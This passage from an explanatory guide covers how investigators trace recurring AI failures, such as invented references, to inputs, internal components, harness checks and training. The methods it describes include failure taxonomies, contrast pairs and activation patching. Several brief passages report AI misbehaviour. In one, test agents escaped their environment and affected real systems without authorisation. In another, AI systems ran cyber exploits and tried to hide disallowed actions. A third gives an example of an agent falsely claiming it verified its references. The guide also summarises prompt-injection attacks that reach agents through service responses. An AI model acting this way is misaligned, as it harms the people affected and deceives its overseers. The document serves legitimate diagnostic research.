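# Tracing recurring AI failures to their internal causes

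## The parts of an AI system and what counts as a cause

Failure attribution means finding out why an AI system keeps making the same kind of mistake. An investigator starts from a behaviour, such as a chatbot regularly inventing references, and works back to whatever in the system produces it. The methods come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but also borrow a good deal from the theory of causation and from engineering.

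Programmers can usually trace an error in a conventional program to a faulty line of code, but a large language model has no such line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the company's developers train its Claude models on large amounts of data instead of programming them directly. The strategies the models acquire lie in the billions of computations behind every word they write, which the developers cannot simply read.

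### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Given a stretch of text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the network keeps and updates for each position in the text.

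The network is a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and both read the residual stream and add something to it. If *r* is the stream on its way into a layer, then on its way out it is, in simplified form:

*r* + (the outputs of the attention heads) + (the output of the MLP)

Each part contributes its own term to a sum, so an investigator can delete or replace one term and let the rest of the network run as usual.

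Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. In the prompt "Name a paper by Marie Curie", a head at the last position may put most of its weight on "Curie" and carry over the information earlier layers have gathered there. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and responds according to the size of the sum. The MLP then adds the neurons' combined output to the stream.

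After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so a token that leads another by 2 points is about 7.4 times as likely. The software around the network uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. The system generates the titles of real and imaginary papers by this same procedure, one token at a time, without consulting a library catalogue.

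A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers that the parts of the network produce while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Most investigators look first at the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but that "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader".

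### From a model to an agent

A transformer only produces text, so it needs a harness to book a flight or repair a program. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. If the model's output contains a tool request in an agreed format, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It may also save notes and feed them back to the model hours later. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps. A model running in this kind of loop is called an agent.

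The loop can fail in many ways even when each of the model's outputs looks sensible. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists agents that select the wrong tool, trust stale memory, skip a validation step, retry endlessly or ask a human for help too late. It also cites experiments in which researchers injected faults into the web traffic around agents and found that reliability depended on both the model and the surrounding implementation.

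Investigators therefore need words for parts of several sizes. A component is a part of the network that one can change on its own: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a feature, which is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable concept. A module performs one function, and is either one or more components working together or a separate part of an agent, such as its memory. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. A function can be spread across heads and neurons in many layers, and can share those parts with other functions. The network's design determines which parts are attention heads, but the claim that six heads form a module for recognising names is empirical and needs evidence.

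A control process is whatever determines which information the system uses, which of several possible responses it gives, and when it checks, continues or stops. Some control processes are code in the harness, which anyone with access can read. Others are inside the network, and the investigator has to infer them from activations. For example, one set of features can push towards an answer while another pushes towards "I don't know".

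### Four true answers to one "why?"

A recurring failure is an error that appears at a measurable rate across a describable class of inputs. For example, a model might invent a reference in eight of every hundred requests for papers by well-known scientists. A single invented reference would not qualify. This familiar error has had public consequences. Pan and colleagues mention that a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently the work of AI.

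Suppose a user asks a research agent for five papers by a famous chemist on a narrow subject, but the chemist wrote only four. The agent returns those four and a fifth that does not exist. What caused the error?

One answer is the input. The user asked for five, and a request for "up to five" might have produced a correct list.

Another is an internal component. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that split activations into more readable features) to look for the origin of invented facts. They found directions that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Pushing activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it had facts on, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. In the chemist's case, a strong signal for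 a familiar name could have suppressed the refusal even though the model had no fifth paper to recall. The experiments make this hypothesis reasonable to test.

A third explanation is the control process. The agent had a search tool, but the harness did not require it to look up each reference before finishing.

Training is another possible cause. Developers commonly refine a model with preference training, which uses examples of better and worse responses. If the people or programs that rated those responses preferred complete lists to lists that honestly left gaps, training would have strengthened whatever computation fills the gaps. Investigators can at least sometimes trace behaviour back this far. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models with their training data, reported that the interpretability company Goodfire had used those materials to trace unwanted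 behaviour to individual training examples.

These answers are compatible because one event can depend on several causes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, starts from David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The wording of the request, the familiarity signal, the missing check and the rating of training examples can all pass that test for the same false reference. Lewis later extended the idea to chains of causes, and three of these four lie along one chain. Training set the weights, the weights and the request together determined the activations, and the activations produced the title. The missing check is a different kind of cause, an absence that allowed the title to reach the user.

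An argument about the "real" cause of a failure is often an argument about who can do something about it. The user can rephrase the request, the operator can add a check and the developer can retrain the model, but these remedies are far from equal. Rephrasing helps with one request. Checking citations against a catalogue would catch many invented papers, but the model would still be just as prone to invent them, which matters once someone runs it without the check.

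### Where reliability engineers place the fault

Engineers who maintain aircraft or power stations have long sorted failures by where they arise. Pan and colleagues adapt this practice to AI with a framework of four levels. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the chemist's fifth paper.

| Level | What fails | The invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data pipeline, its retrieval system or the software that serves it | The model outputs a paper that does not exist |
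| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of sensing, thinking and acting, including its checks and stopping rules | The agent finishes without a catalogue search |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Compliance with rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety and oversight | The agent tells the user that it verified every reference |
| 4. Network and governance | Arrangements among several agents, or the oversight around them | A second agent copies the list into a report that nobody has the job of reviewing |

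A serious incident can involve failures at several levels. Pan and colleagues class the Deloitte report as mainly a Level 1 failure, but they find failures at all four levels in recent cybersecurity testing incidents. In these, an agent found a network path out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems without authorisation and exposed weak oversight of the test.

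The levels do not exactly match the four answers to "why?". A reliability engineer treats the whole model as one component, so the familiarity signal and any control process inside the network both fall under Level 1, while a missing check in the harness belongs to Level 2. The input has no level and belongs instead to what Pan and colleagues call the operational envelope, the range of users, inputs and conditions for which a claim of reliability holds. Training has no level either, and their analysis lists poor training data among the causes that can contribute to failures at more than one level. The framework is useful for recording where a fault appeared and for recognizing that there may be no broken part. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears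 to have failed in isolation.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The strength of a causal claim depends on the kind of evidence behind it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to language models, using refusals as its example. The hierarchy also carries over easily to references.

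An investigator observes by recording activations during a thousand requests for papers, and finds that some direction is unusually active whenever the model invents one. The probability of an invention given the activation, *p*(*y* | *h*), therefore differs from the overall probability, *p*(*y*). By Joshi and colleagues' standard, this supports the claim that one can predict inventions from that layer, but it does not establish that the layer produces them. An earlier layer might encode the author's fame, and fame might cause both the activation and the invention. A larger sample of the same kind would not rule this out. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models of the standard type, observational data do not determine the answers to the two higher kinds of question.

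To intervene, the investigator sets the activation to a chosen value, lets the rest of the network run and counts again. The notation is *p*(*y* | do(*h* = *h′*)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value copied from another run, a technique known as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues call the resulting change in the measured outcome the indirect effect. If the rate of invented papers falls from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, the activation affects the failure under the conditions of the test. For Joshi and colleagues, that result would not justify calling the activation *the* mechanism or assuming that the effect holds for new kinds of prompt.

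A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened, such as whether the model, having invented this chemist's fifth paper, would have declined if the activation had been lower. The fall from 20 to 5 does not answer this, because the intervention may have fixed fifteen cases and left the other five unchanged, or fixed eighteen and caused three new ones. Either way, nobody can tell from the totals which group the chemist belongs to.

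Investigators of neural networks can rerun a prompt with the same random choices and change only one activation. Doctors have no equivalent, because they cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result can support a claim about that single run, but they regard counterfactual claims in general as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their reason is that interventions alone do not establish what the edited numbers represent. An investigator can easily specify an edit to a few hundred numbers, but must know what those numbers represent to say that the edit changed only the model's familiarity with a name.

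Confusing these kinds of evidence can misdirect repairs. Joshi and colleagues point to classifiers that predict a behaviour from activations with high accuracy, even though pushing the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change the behaviour. An engineer who took the classifier's accuracy as a diagnosis would have tried to fix the problem in the wrong place.

### Why laboratories now look for root causes

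For years this was mostly a concern of basic research. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour had become one of its main directions. The team had historically aimed to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

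Lindsey argues, in part, that what a model writes may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the computation that leads to a bad action is left unwritten, an investigator has to look for it in the activations.

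Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that such incidents also create a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and public explanations that outsiders can follow. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

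## Defining a recurring failure from behaviour

Investigations usually start from a few screenshots, a complaint that an agent "never finishes things", or a benchmark score that fell after an update. Investigators cannot tell from these which runs show the same failure. So before looking inside the network, they have to collect cases, write a description that fits the failing ones and excludes similar ones, and measure how often the failure happens. They also need contrast pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical inputs, only one of which triggers the failure.

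### From a failed run to a failure mode

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for collecting and describing failures. Its software sets tasks for agents, checks the results automatically and sorts the failures. In the paper's running example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report.

Each test, or probe, has a working environment, an instruction, a checker that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a reference solution to show that the task is possible. A failure is then

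*r* = (*s*, *z*, *u*, *e*)

where *s* is the probe, *z* is the trajectory (the full record of what the agent did and observed), *u* is a short summary and *e* is an explanation. The explanation has four parts: what the agent did wrong or left out, the point in the task where this happened, the condition that triggered it, and what the agent should have done instead. In the example, the agent left out the save, after the computation, in a task that required a file, and should have written that file. One bad run can contain several failures in this sense.

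A failure mode is a triple (*c*, *R*, *B*), where *c* is a description in ordinary language, *R* is a set of failures that fit it (*c*(*r*) = 1) and *B* is a set of failures that do not (*c*(*r*) = 0). ProbeAgent fills *B* with near misses, the failures that most resemble those in *R* but belong to other groups. For example, the description "stops after computing without delivering the required file" should cover an agent that forgets to export a spreadsheet but not one that tries to write the file and gets an error, even though the file is missing in both cases. Without *B*, a description as broad as "the agent did not finish" would be accepted because it fits every failure in *R*.

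Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight conventional categories, and 264 of them fell under "incomplete". ProbeAgent spread the same 264 across 163 groups, including agents that planned a tool call but never issued it and agents that kept researching until the run ended. Someone searching a network for the cause of "incomplete" work would probably be looking for many different causes at once.

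The number of failure modes found depends partly on the settings, though, so the figure of 163 should be treated with caution. When Huang and colleagues dropped the rule that members of a group must resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group held 650 of the 961 failures. Two human annotators mostly agreed with ProbeAgent's descriptions. They accepted 28 and 26 of the 30 it had assigned, and each rejected 25 of 30 near misses.

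An agent sometimes fails a test because the test is flawed. A manual audit of 20 of ProbeAgent's environments found that six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, even after automated checks had removed hundreds of candidates.

Of ProbeAgent's 565 groups, 361 contain a single case, which is too few to measure a rate or count as a recurring failure. To test whether an error recurs, ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if the suspected trigger is a requirement to save a file, a spreadsheet analysis task might become a database query task with the same requirement. ProbeAgent classes the error as agent behaviour if there are at least three siblings and the agent repeats the error in at least two-thirds of them.

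Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way. Only 20 met the threshold, 26 recurred in too few siblings, and 48 recurred in none. The remaining 25 had fewer than three siblings to test. Each explanation had come from a careful reading of a real failure, so the low yield is a reason to be cautious about diagnosing an agent from one transcript.

The verdicts are rough and can err in either direction. Three runs on each of three siblings make nine runs. If a model invents references in 8 of every 100 requests, nine independent runs will contain no invented references about 47% of the time (0.92⁹), and the error will look specific to the original task. But a sibling counts if the error occurs in just one of its three runs, so two errors in nine runs can qualify as agent behaviour.

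### Counts without a comparison

A failure rate must be measured on a fixed set of inputs chosen without regard to the result. ProbeAgent's counts of discovered failures don't meet this standard, because the software creates new tasks as it runs and follows up on the failures it finds. Huang and colleagues therefore also ran the agents on the same five environments, with 18 matched trials per agent. Kimi K3 failed 4 trials (22.2%) and GPT-5.4-nano failed 17 (94.4%). With so few trials, Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%.

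Even a precise count of failure modes can mislead if it covers only failed runs. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used catalogue, was built by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) with six expert annotators from the records of seven multi-agent systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites the MAST paper's observation that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". An engineer who labelled a hundred failed runs and found faulty verification in most of them would therefore not have enough evidence to conclude that it caused the failures.

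The remedy is to label successful runs too. Suppose the engineer compares two models and finds faulty verification in 60% of the first model's failed runs and 12% of its successful ones, and in 90% of the second model's failed runs and 45% of its successful ones. Faulty verification is then five times as common in failures as in successes for the first model but only twice as common for the second, even though the second model has the higher rate among failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that verification problems were common on a set of programming tasks, but it applied MAST only to failed runs, so its results don't show whether the problems were more common in failures than in successes.

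The labels are also less stable than a percentage makes them seem. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised together and then chose a main category for each failure from a short list based on MAST. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models doing the labelling can also disagree about the detailed cause of a failure, even with identical inputs and definitions.

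*ActBench* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how a count of failures can mislead. The benchmark has 300 pairs of harmless and malicious tasks, with 24,000 recorded runs. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks examined, the harmful content reached the agent in a response from a service. In the rest, it came through local files and similar sources. But service responses also delivered the attack in 225 of the 266 task pairs that could be labelled, or 84.6%, so the count is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks delivered that way.

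Adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio between the channels was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval extends well to either side of it, so the data don't show which channel is more dangerous or that the two are equally dangerous. Dividing successes by exposures wouldn't settle the question, because the agent's first exposure could be found in the records for 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others.

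### Contrast pairs

A better test would put the same malicious text into the same task twice, once in a service response and once in a file. Any consistent difference in the agent's behaviour would come from the channel. For the chemist who wrote four papers, the test could compare a request for four papers with an otherwise identical request for five. One pair could give an odd result by chance, so an investigator would repeat this with many chemists.

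Sibling tasks, which keep the trigger and change everything around it, show how far a failure spreads. To find what sets the failure off, researchers can add contrast pairs, in which only the trigger differs. Closely matched pairs also make it easier to study the network's internals later, because any difference in activations is less likely to come from the prompt's topic or length. When an agent goes wrong late in a long run, researchers can make the equivalent comparison by replaying the run from a chosen point with one thing changed.

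### One symptom, perhaps two causes

Knowing what triggers an error does not explain how the input leads to it. The physician Jihoon Jeong has proposed borrowing from medicine to organise this problem. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) presents 20 case reports on AI systems and separates a model's weights (the "Core") from its instructions and surroundings (the "Shell"). Two of the cases concern Hazel_OC, an agent that operated on a social platform called Moltbook, and both look like rigidity.

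In the first case, the agent received 312 instructions over 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous. It asked no clarifying questions and got 54% of the ambiguous ones right. In the second case, it followed its instructions 94% of the time, compared with the usual 65%, and its user was less satisfied and corrected it more often. Jeong attributes the reluctance to ask to preference training, in which a question can look like incompetence, and the excessive obedience to instructions that suppress the model's judgement. If this is right, loosening the instructions should reduce the excessive obedience but do little about the reluctance to ask.

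The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Both cases rest on the agent's reports about itself, which Jeong places at the lowest of four levels of evidence. Jeong also classifies both as side effects of preference training, and lists the obedience case under a second heading as well. After a written rule about when to ask for clarification was introduced, there were ten days without any rework, so a change of instructions appeared to fix a habit that supposedly came from training. An instruction can counteract a trained tendency, so the rule's apparent success doesn't show what caused the habit. The two cases show how one symptom could have two causes, but they don't establish that this symptom does.

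### What a clinical label adds

The case reports are part of a larger programme that Jeong (2026) sets out in *Model Medicine*, with 15 subdisciplines ranging from model anatomy to therapeutics. Jeong compares current interpretability research to sixteenth-century anatomy, because researchers can see the organs but can't yet diagnose a disease. By Jeong's account, a scanning tool for models works, but a temperament index has had little validation and the framework for treatment is "entirely theoretical".

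M-CARE supplies the diagnostic part: a 13-section report form, five categories of disorder, and an assessment along four axes (the weights, the instructions, how well these fit together, and the context). Like ProbeAgent's definitions, a shared form lets other investigators look for the condition in another model using the same criteria, and report when it is absent.

A label defined by a behaviour cannot explain that behaviour. Saying that an agent fails to ask questions because it has "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" only restates the observation. Jeong intends the categories to group cases by mechanism, but most of the mechanisms are themselves inferred from behaviour. Eight of the 20 cases are at the lowest level of evidence, eleven are at the next, and no one has independently replicated any of them.

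In the remaining case, a controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions and about 20% with competitive ones, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the change in that game. Strategic instructions made little difference in chess, and neither result shows where in the network an instruction takes effect.

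In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to studies that prompt models to produce depressed or anxious text. They argue that similar symptoms need not reflect similar computations. They trained sparse autoencoders to find features for symptoms such as guilt and risk-seeking in twelve models, then strengthened those features and measured how the models' decisions changed. The psychiatric vocabulary is open to dispute, but the experiment could have produced a negative result.

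### Inferring modules from separate failures

Neuropsychologists have a method for going from behaviour to modules without opening the skull. If a brain injury damages one ability and spares another, they call it a single dissociation. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the two patients together make a double dissociation. The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose a developer retrains a model in two ways and tests all three versions on requests for scientific papers, with these invented results:

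| Version | Names the paper when it exists | Declines when it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% |
| A | 88% | 35% |
| B | 55% | 78% |

Version A has mostly stopped declining but names papers about as well as the original did, a pattern called a single dissociation. The retraining may have damaged a module for declining. Or declining may be the harder of two jobs that draw on one shared capacity, in which case a modest loss of that capacity could ruin declining and barely affect naming.

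Version B makes the shared-capacity explanation much less likely. If both scores rise with the amount of that capacity, version A must have less of it than B because it declines less reliably (35% against 78%), but also more because it names papers more reliably (88% against 55%). Both can't be true, so something other than one shared capacity must account for the results.

The difference between versions A and B needn't come from separate modules for naming papers and declining to answer. The two versions could have the same knowledge and differ only in how readily they answer. The argument assumed that more of the shared quantity helps with both jobs, but lowering the threshold for answering helps with naming papers and hurts declining. An investigator could check this explanation by sorting B's errors. A threshold is a good explanation if B mostly declines when it should name a paper,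 but not if it mostly gives wrong titles.

A more general objection comes from an artificial network that the psychologist David Plaut analysed in 1995, which pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place mainly affected concrete words and damage in another mainly affected abstract words, although the network had no separable components for the two. The inference also assumes that the systems were organised the same way to begin with and that damage only takes things away. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so versions A and B may do both jobs in new ways. Comparing enough models on enough tasks will also produce some crossed results by chance.

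Failures that occur together are also hard to interpret, because they may not be separate conditions. Four of M-CARE's conditions, including the reluctance to ask questions and a tendency to finish tasks that the agent should have abandoned, came from one agent, Hazel_OC. Jeong acknowledges that the four could be parts of one behavioural profile, and that only observations of other agents can show whether they occur separately.

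Categories borrowed from human psychology may not match real divisions within a model. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, in groups such as working memory and cognitive control. If the groups matched real divisions within the models, a model family's score on one task should be easier to predict from its general ability and its scores on the group's other tasks than from its general ability alone. Adding those scores reduced the prediction error by only 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%, and about 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well. Models could still have a working-memory module, but given this result, a low working-memory score is little reason for an investigator to look for one.

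### Tests of control and what they leave open

Several of these tasks are relevant to control processes because the required response competes with a tempting one. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label. The items are much like contrast pairs, since they differ mainly in whether the word and the colour agree.

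Human accuracy fell from .976 on agreeing items to .925 on conflicting items. The models' accuracy fell from .926 to .555, and on conflicting items they answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, against 4.2% for humans. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop exceeded the human drop by an average of .043 (interval −.031 to .142), compared with .320 across all 54 models. The effect may therefore be largely a weakness of smaller models. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models.

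The obvious explanation is that models have trouble suppressing the word, but some may never have understood whether to report the word or the colour. A model that always repeated the word would score perfectly whenever word and colour agreed, so .926 on those items doesn't show that the models understood the task. The text version also has no human score, because the human figures come from the original experiment, which used coloured ink and time pressure.

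Another task counts against a general weakness in holding back responses. When the models had to respond to one colour and withhold a response to others, they responded wrongly 25.4% of the time, which was not reliably different from 21.4% for people. The nine largest models made no such errors. Models and people can also show the same effect but differ in how often they make other errors. In a memory task, both were more likely to accept a wrong letter if it resembled the right answer, but models also accepted 32.8% of ordinary wrong letters, compared with 7.1% for people.

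de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar ambiguities in tests of executive function, the abilities involved in directing attention and switching between tasks. They gave six open models, all now old, a card-sorting game with a hidden rule that changed from time to time. The models were right in 27% to 44% of trials, where people typically manage 70% to 80%, and in 31% to 50% of trials they sorted by the previous rule. That looks like another case of rigidity. But the models' accuracy didn't rise the longer a rule stayed in force, so they may never have worked out the current rule, and "failure to switch" may be the wrong description.

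In the flanker task, the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. De Langis and colleagues found nearly perfect accuracy when the neighbours called for the same response, and about 40% to 60% when they called for the other one. Guessing between the two responses would give 50%, and always following the neighbours would give close to zero. Hou and colleagues used arrows instead of letters and found that, on average, conflict increased models' errors only slightly more than humans'. This average is misleading because 36 of the 54 models did not reliably beat chance even when the arrows agreed. Among the other 18, the excess over humans was .319.

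De Langis and colleagues say that they cannot tell weak inhibition apart from difficulty with the idea of a "centre". Asking the same models to copy out the middle letter of the same strings would narrow this down. If a model copies the letter correctly but still gives the response for the neighbouring letters, it can find the centre, so its error must arise between finding the letter and choosing the response. Locating the error requires changing the activations between those two steps.

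## Testing internal components by intervention

The standard way to make such a change is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the second run's output then shifts towards the first run's, the copied activation carries some of the information that makes the two outputs differ.

### A single patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome". Researchers call the Eiffel Tower prompt "clean" and the Colosseum prompt "corrupted", although the Colosseum prompt contains no error. In work on failures, the clean and corrupted prompts are a contrast pair, and the corrupted one is usually the one that triggers the error.

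The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. The later parts of the network compute as usual from the altered value.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4.0 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", and −2.0 in the corrupted run, which makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely as "Paris". With the patch it is 2.5. The recovery is then

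(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Two heads might each recover 0.75 on their own, so recovery doesn't measure a head's share of the effect.

The investigator repeats the patched run for every component of interest, and the whole procedure for many pairs of prompts. The choice of pair determines what the search can find, because patching doesn't reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives three prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian locates those that respond to the language, and asking for the country instead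 of the city locates those that select which fact to recall.

For the chemist who wrote four papers, comparing a request for five with a request for four would therefore find components that respond to the number requested. To find components that represent what the model has learned about the author, the investigator would keep the request for five and swap in a chemist who wrote five papers. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

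### Removing a component

Ablation needs only one prompt. The investigator removes a component's contribution and checks whether the behaviour still occurs. Zero ablation replaces the component's value with zero. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A neuron's normal value may be far from zero, so later layers may receive inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average value over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on one other input.

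Ablation finds any component that the task needs, including those that handle English grammar or keep a list in order. If removing a head stops a model from inventing references, the head may have contributed to the invention, or the model may have lost the ability to write a bibliography. Patching between matched prompts holds most of these general abilities constant, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it in most situations. However, it misses needed components that behave the same way on both prompts.

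### Direct and indirect effects

Patching has roots in causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps.

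Given "The nurse said that", a model continued with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Write *y*(text, component) for this ratio, where the second entry names the text from which the component takes its value. The three effects are then

- total effect = *y*(man, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1
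- direct effect = *y*(man, nurse) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = *y*(nurse, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect is about 93. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the word but holds the component at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the word the same and gives the component the value it would have had with "man", which is an activation patch.

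In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads together had as much effect on bias as changing all of them. The heads acted largely independently. Across model sizes, the sum of their separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by no more than 11.3%. But the separate effects of neurons in the smallest standard GPT-2 added up to only 4.0, less than 4% of the 112.3 effect of changing them all at once.

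### Breaking a good run and restoring a bad one

An investigator can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that the two directions test different things. Suppose that whether a later component produces the right answer depends on heads A and B, both of which carry the right signal only in the clean run.

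| How the heads combine | Break A in the good run | Restore A in the bad run |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate: either head is enough | The answer stays right, because B still works | The answer becomes right |
| AND gate: both heads are needed | The answer becomes wrong | The answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted |

Breaking a good run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring a bad run tests whether it is sufficient. In an OR gate, either head is enough, so an investigator who only breaks good runs will wrongly rule out both. In an AND gate, both heads are needed, so an investigator who only restores bad runs will make the same mistake. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, says that if restoring an activation changes nothing, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. An AND gate is an exception, because restoring head A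 alone changes nothing even though it holds half of the required information.

Both patterns occur in real networks. A head that depends on an earlier head forms an AND gate with it, and a backup head that takes over when another fails forms an OR gate.

The gates also show why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and effects are measured as differences instead of ratios, moving from the bad prompt to the good one has a total effect of 1. The indirect effect through A and the direct effect, which passes through B, are both 1 with an OR gate and both 0 with an AND gate.

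If a model needs both head A and head B to answer correctly, losing either one is enough to cause the failure. The same recurring failure could then come from head A on some inputs and head B on others, so repairing A would fix only some of the cases.

Restoring a late component in a bad run can recover the whole behaviour even when the error began much earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Breaking the good run reveals the head, the neuron and both input words. Restoring the bad run reveals only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects everything that happened before it.

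### Following one connection

Ordinary patching can show that head A affects the answer, but not by which route, because the patch can affect every later part of the network. If A's output also affects head B, A might influence the answer only through B, or it might influence the answer directly while B amplifies or dampens the result.

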